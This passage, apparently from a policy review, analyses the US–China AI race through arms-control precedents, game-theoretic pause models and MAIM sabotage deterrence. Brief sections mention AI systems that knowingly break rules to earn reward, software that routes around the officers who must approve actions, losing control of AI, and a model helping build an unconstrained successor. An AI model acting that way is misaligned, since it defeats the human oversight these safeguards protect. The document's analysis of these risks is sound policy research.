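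Armies have obeyed limits on use during arms races. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but let countries make and store it. Britain and Germany had large stocks in the Second World War, but neither used gas against the other on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation probably mattered more than the treaty. Italy had also ratified the protocol, but it used mustard gas in 1935 and 1936 against Ethiopia, which could not retaliate with gas. This suggests that a limit on use is less secure when one side is far ahead.

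A lead in AI capability matters less if breaking the rule would hurt both sides. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their warships and aircraft at sea. The agreement survived even though both navies kept building ships, because neither side gained from accidental collisions. Similarly, neither side would gain from breaking a promise that software will not start a war, at least while both countries' nuclear forces can survive an attack.

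However, these precedents involved weapons that did what their operators told them. Rendall and colleagues note that some AI systems already knowingly break rules to earn a reward in training. A rule requiring human approval fails if the software finds a way around the officers who obey it. For a nuclear missile, having no wire between the software and the launch system is good protection against this. This is harder to arrange for a drone, whose own software has to release the weapon after a person approves. Limits on biological misuse are harder still to separate from the capability race, since they work partly through the model itself.

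### Do narrow agreements lead to wider ones?

Supporters of narrow agreements hope these agreements will give rivals practice in cooperating. Patell and Guest argue that diplomacy creates forums, relationships and channels that governments can later use to negotiate more demanding commitments. Fujimoto and Benz note that the United States and the Soviet Union began serious nuclear arms control only after the American advantage had largely disappeared and new weapons had made both sides less secure. If AI follows the same course, modest talks could keep officials in contact until their governments are ready to commit to more.

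But keeping a small promise may be weak evidence of how a government would behave with a large advantage. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A government that meant to dominate its rival would have every reason to behave well until it was strong enough to succeed. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a government's intentions change because it has new leaders or because power has changed what the same leaders want.

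The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is evidence for both sides of this argument. It stopped the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. This reduced radioactive fallout, which had been a major cause of public opposition to testing. The superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more after the treaty than before it. A treaty banning all tests did not open for signature until 1996 and has never entered into force. But the superpowers had agreed on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons by 1968 and on limits to their own arsenals by 1972.

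Narrow agreements could also make a wider one less attractive by making the race safer. In the illustrative model used earlier, suppose that open competition in frontier AI brings each country a benefit of 8 and a danger of 12, so both prefer mutual restraint. If an incident channel and other safeguards cut the danger to 7, competition is worth a net 1 to each country and neither wants a limit. This is a good result if the danger has really fallen, but if the safeguards have only reassured people, the governments will have given up a limit they still need.

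### How bad would losing control have to be?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, is the most explicit attempt to find out when rivals would accept a limit. It models two states, a front-runner and a laggard, that each choose once between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states get −C.

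A state does better by pausing when its rival pauses if:

C ≥ (W ÷ k) × (1 − e^(−k/σ)) × q − 1

Here k is the risk from racing, and q is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But one state always wins in their formulas, so in practice σ measures how much luck affects which one. If the rival races, pausing is still better when:

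C ≥ ((1 − k) × W ÷ k) × (e^(k/σ) − 1) × q − 1

The table gives thresholds calculated from these formulas. Unless otherwise noted, the states are equally capable, W is 1, σ is 0.1 and the risk is 15 per cent.

| Case | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| More luck (σ = 0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
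| Risk of 5 per cent | C above 2.9 | C above 5.2 |
| Risk of 30 per cent | C above 0.6 | C above 21.3 |
| Front-runner with a 90 per cent chance of winning | Any C | C above 1.0 |
| Laggard with a 10 per cent chance of winning | C above 3.7 | C above 16.8 |

C is how bad losing control would be relative to how good a safe win would be. With the starting values, both states race if C is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. In between, they are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does. Anyone who thinks losing control could mean human extinction would put C much higher than 1.6, so most of the argument depends on whether leaders take that possibility seriously.

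The 15 per cent risk is the paper's rough figure, based on surveys of AI researchers. The threshold for pausing together changes little if the true risk is 5 per cent, partly because the formulas assume that a less risky race is also slower. The same assumption makes it harder to pause alone when the risk is higher, because a rival who takes more risk also moves faster.

In this model the front-runner is more willing to pause than the laggard. Pausing here means developing superintelligence slowly and with perfect safety, and the front-runner keeps its lead while it does so. Neither state gives up the benefits of superintelligence or loses anything by waiting. If pausing reduced each state's payoff by 0.1, a tenth of the value of a safe win, the first threshold in the table would rise from 1.6 to about 2.4. A permanent ban would lower the payoffs far more, so the result supports a careful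 slowdown better than it supports never building superintelligence.

The model also has no variable for the chance of detecting cheating. Each state chooses once and cannot respond to what its rival does. The paper lists the lack of repeated moves and the single decision-maker for each country among the model's limitations. So the model can suggest when two governments would want a moratorium, but not whether they could enforce one.

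Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. They cite open letters, opinion polls, Britain's 2023 AI safety summit and Biden's AI safety order of the same year. But Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, and public opinion polls do not measure what presidents believe. They accept that competition still dominates. Two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, though this does not affect whether their formulas are correct.

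Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without a formal model. They argue that a country that joins the race might lose it, start a war or lose control of its AI, and that losing control would threaten everyone, including the winner. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. This does not imply a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, since such an AI might be weak or its developers might stop it. Without the danger of losing control, their case would rest on the risks of defeat and war, which did not stop governments from racing in the past.

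Their paper also gives a reason to doubt that official views will change soon. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. That would make them less likely to go to war over it, but also less likely to accept a limit that requires sacrifices.

### How much would the winner gain?

A government may accept a high risk of losing control if it thinks coming second would be just as bad. Advocates of racing often expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other country. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from this view and change the values of the four outcomes as they add their own arguments. They warn that these values are meaningful mainly as a ranking.

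| What the values take into account | Race alone | Neither races | Both race | Hold back alone | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Plus the dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Plus doubts about the winner's advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline |
| Plus the benefits of cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Assurance game |

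Much of the paper is about the dangers of a race, but lowering the value of both countries racing from 2 to 1 doesn't change the pattern. The conclusion depends more on the winner's advantage and the benefits of cooperation. If racing alone were worth 6 in the last row, the prisoner's dilemma would return. The paper's case would be stronger if it also subtracted something for danger when a country races alone, since that country might lose control too.

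They doubt, for several reasons, that the winner would dominate. A slightly better model may not be enough, and a country might need a lead of many generations. Rivals can steal models, and AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five recognised levels of security against theft. A lead might grow quickly if AI sped up its own development, but the authors reply that this would also make it more likely that no country stayed in control. They do not claim to have ruled out a decisive advantage.

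If the final numbers are taken literally, holding back is worthwhile for a government that thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to do the same. If the value of neither side racing were 3.5 instead of 5, that threshold would rise to two-thirds. Small changes in the expected gain from cooperation can therefore greatly change how much trust governments need. The authors avoid saying what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think that case is unrealistic, partly because holding back makes a rival less likely to race.

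These papers provide less independent support for each other than papers by separate authors would. Leonard Dung is an author of all three papers that argue against racing, and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum is an author of two of them.

### Could the leader promise not to use its lead?

Patell and Guest consider having the United States promise not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries, so that it could keep its lead without frightening China into a preventive war. They call this restraint, but the promise would be one-sided and would limit only how the United States uses frontier AI. It would not slow the race to develop more capable systems.

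It is hard to make the promise believable. Spending money now to show good intentions would not help much, because a government that planned to dominate others would willingly spend as much to avoid an early attack. A penalty for breaking the promise would work better. For instance, the United States could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its word. But if domination were worth 100 to an aggressive government, a penalty of 20 would not deter it.

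The United States could also train its models to refuse to help violate other countries' sovereignty. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and China would need to know that the United States had no secret model without this training. A model that obeyed the rule might also help build a successor that did not. Stronger versions of a promise to do this would therefore require much of the same inspection as a limit on capability.

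Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint would be very hard if everyone knew that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power, but easier if China was unsure. Suppose China sees a 50 per cent chance that such power is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it if it is, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. China's overall estimate of the risk of being destroyed this way would be 12.5 per cent. If American promises cut the last figure to 20 per cent, the overall risk would fall to 5 per cent. But if China became certain that the United States would gain this power, the risk would be 20 per cent even with the promises.

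So American restraint might reassure China now but stop doing so as the evidence for a decisive advantage grew. The conclusion depends on how long the uncertainty about that advantage lasts and how much Washington would gain by breaking its word.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested in 2025 that threats could hold back the race even if countries don't trust each other. Under what they call mutually assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, countries would disable any rival's project that seemed likely to produce superintelligence. They would use covert sabotage or hacking if possible, and could bomb data centres as a last resort. The name recalls mutually assured destruction, in which each nuclear power avoids attacking because the other could retaliate.

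If the threat worked, a government could no longer expect to lead by racing, so it might settle for mutual restraint even if it would rather lead. Let G be what it would gain from a successful project, K what it would lose if its rival attacked the project, and s the chance that the rival stops it in time. Compared with not starting, the project is a bad bet if:

s > G ÷ (G + K)

If G and K are both 10, the rival needs more than a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project. If an attack would only destroy some computers and K is 2.5, it needs more than 80 per cent. If the attack might start a war and K is 40, 20 per cent is enough, but the rival might then also be afraid to attack.

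The rival has to detect the project, decide to act and succeed. If the chances of these steps are 90, 70 and 80 per cent, s, the chance of all three happening, is about 50 per cent. If better concealment cuts the chance of detection to 45 per cent, s falls to about 25 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show why deterrence needs good intelligence about a rival's AI projects.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think MAIM might gain time but doubt that it would last. Bombing a data centre does not destroy what researchers have learned, and better algorithms and distributed training may eventually make large data centres unnecessary. Companies will improve their defences against hacking and sabotage. If missiles became the only way to stop a project, a mistaken belief about what was inside a building could start a war.

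The threat also works only if both governments take superintelligence seriously and each knows that the other does. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another to stop apparently harmless research. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and think a government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

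A policy of sabotage would also make the incident channel between Washington and Beijing harder to trust, because each government would know that the other was prepared to disable its data centres in secret.
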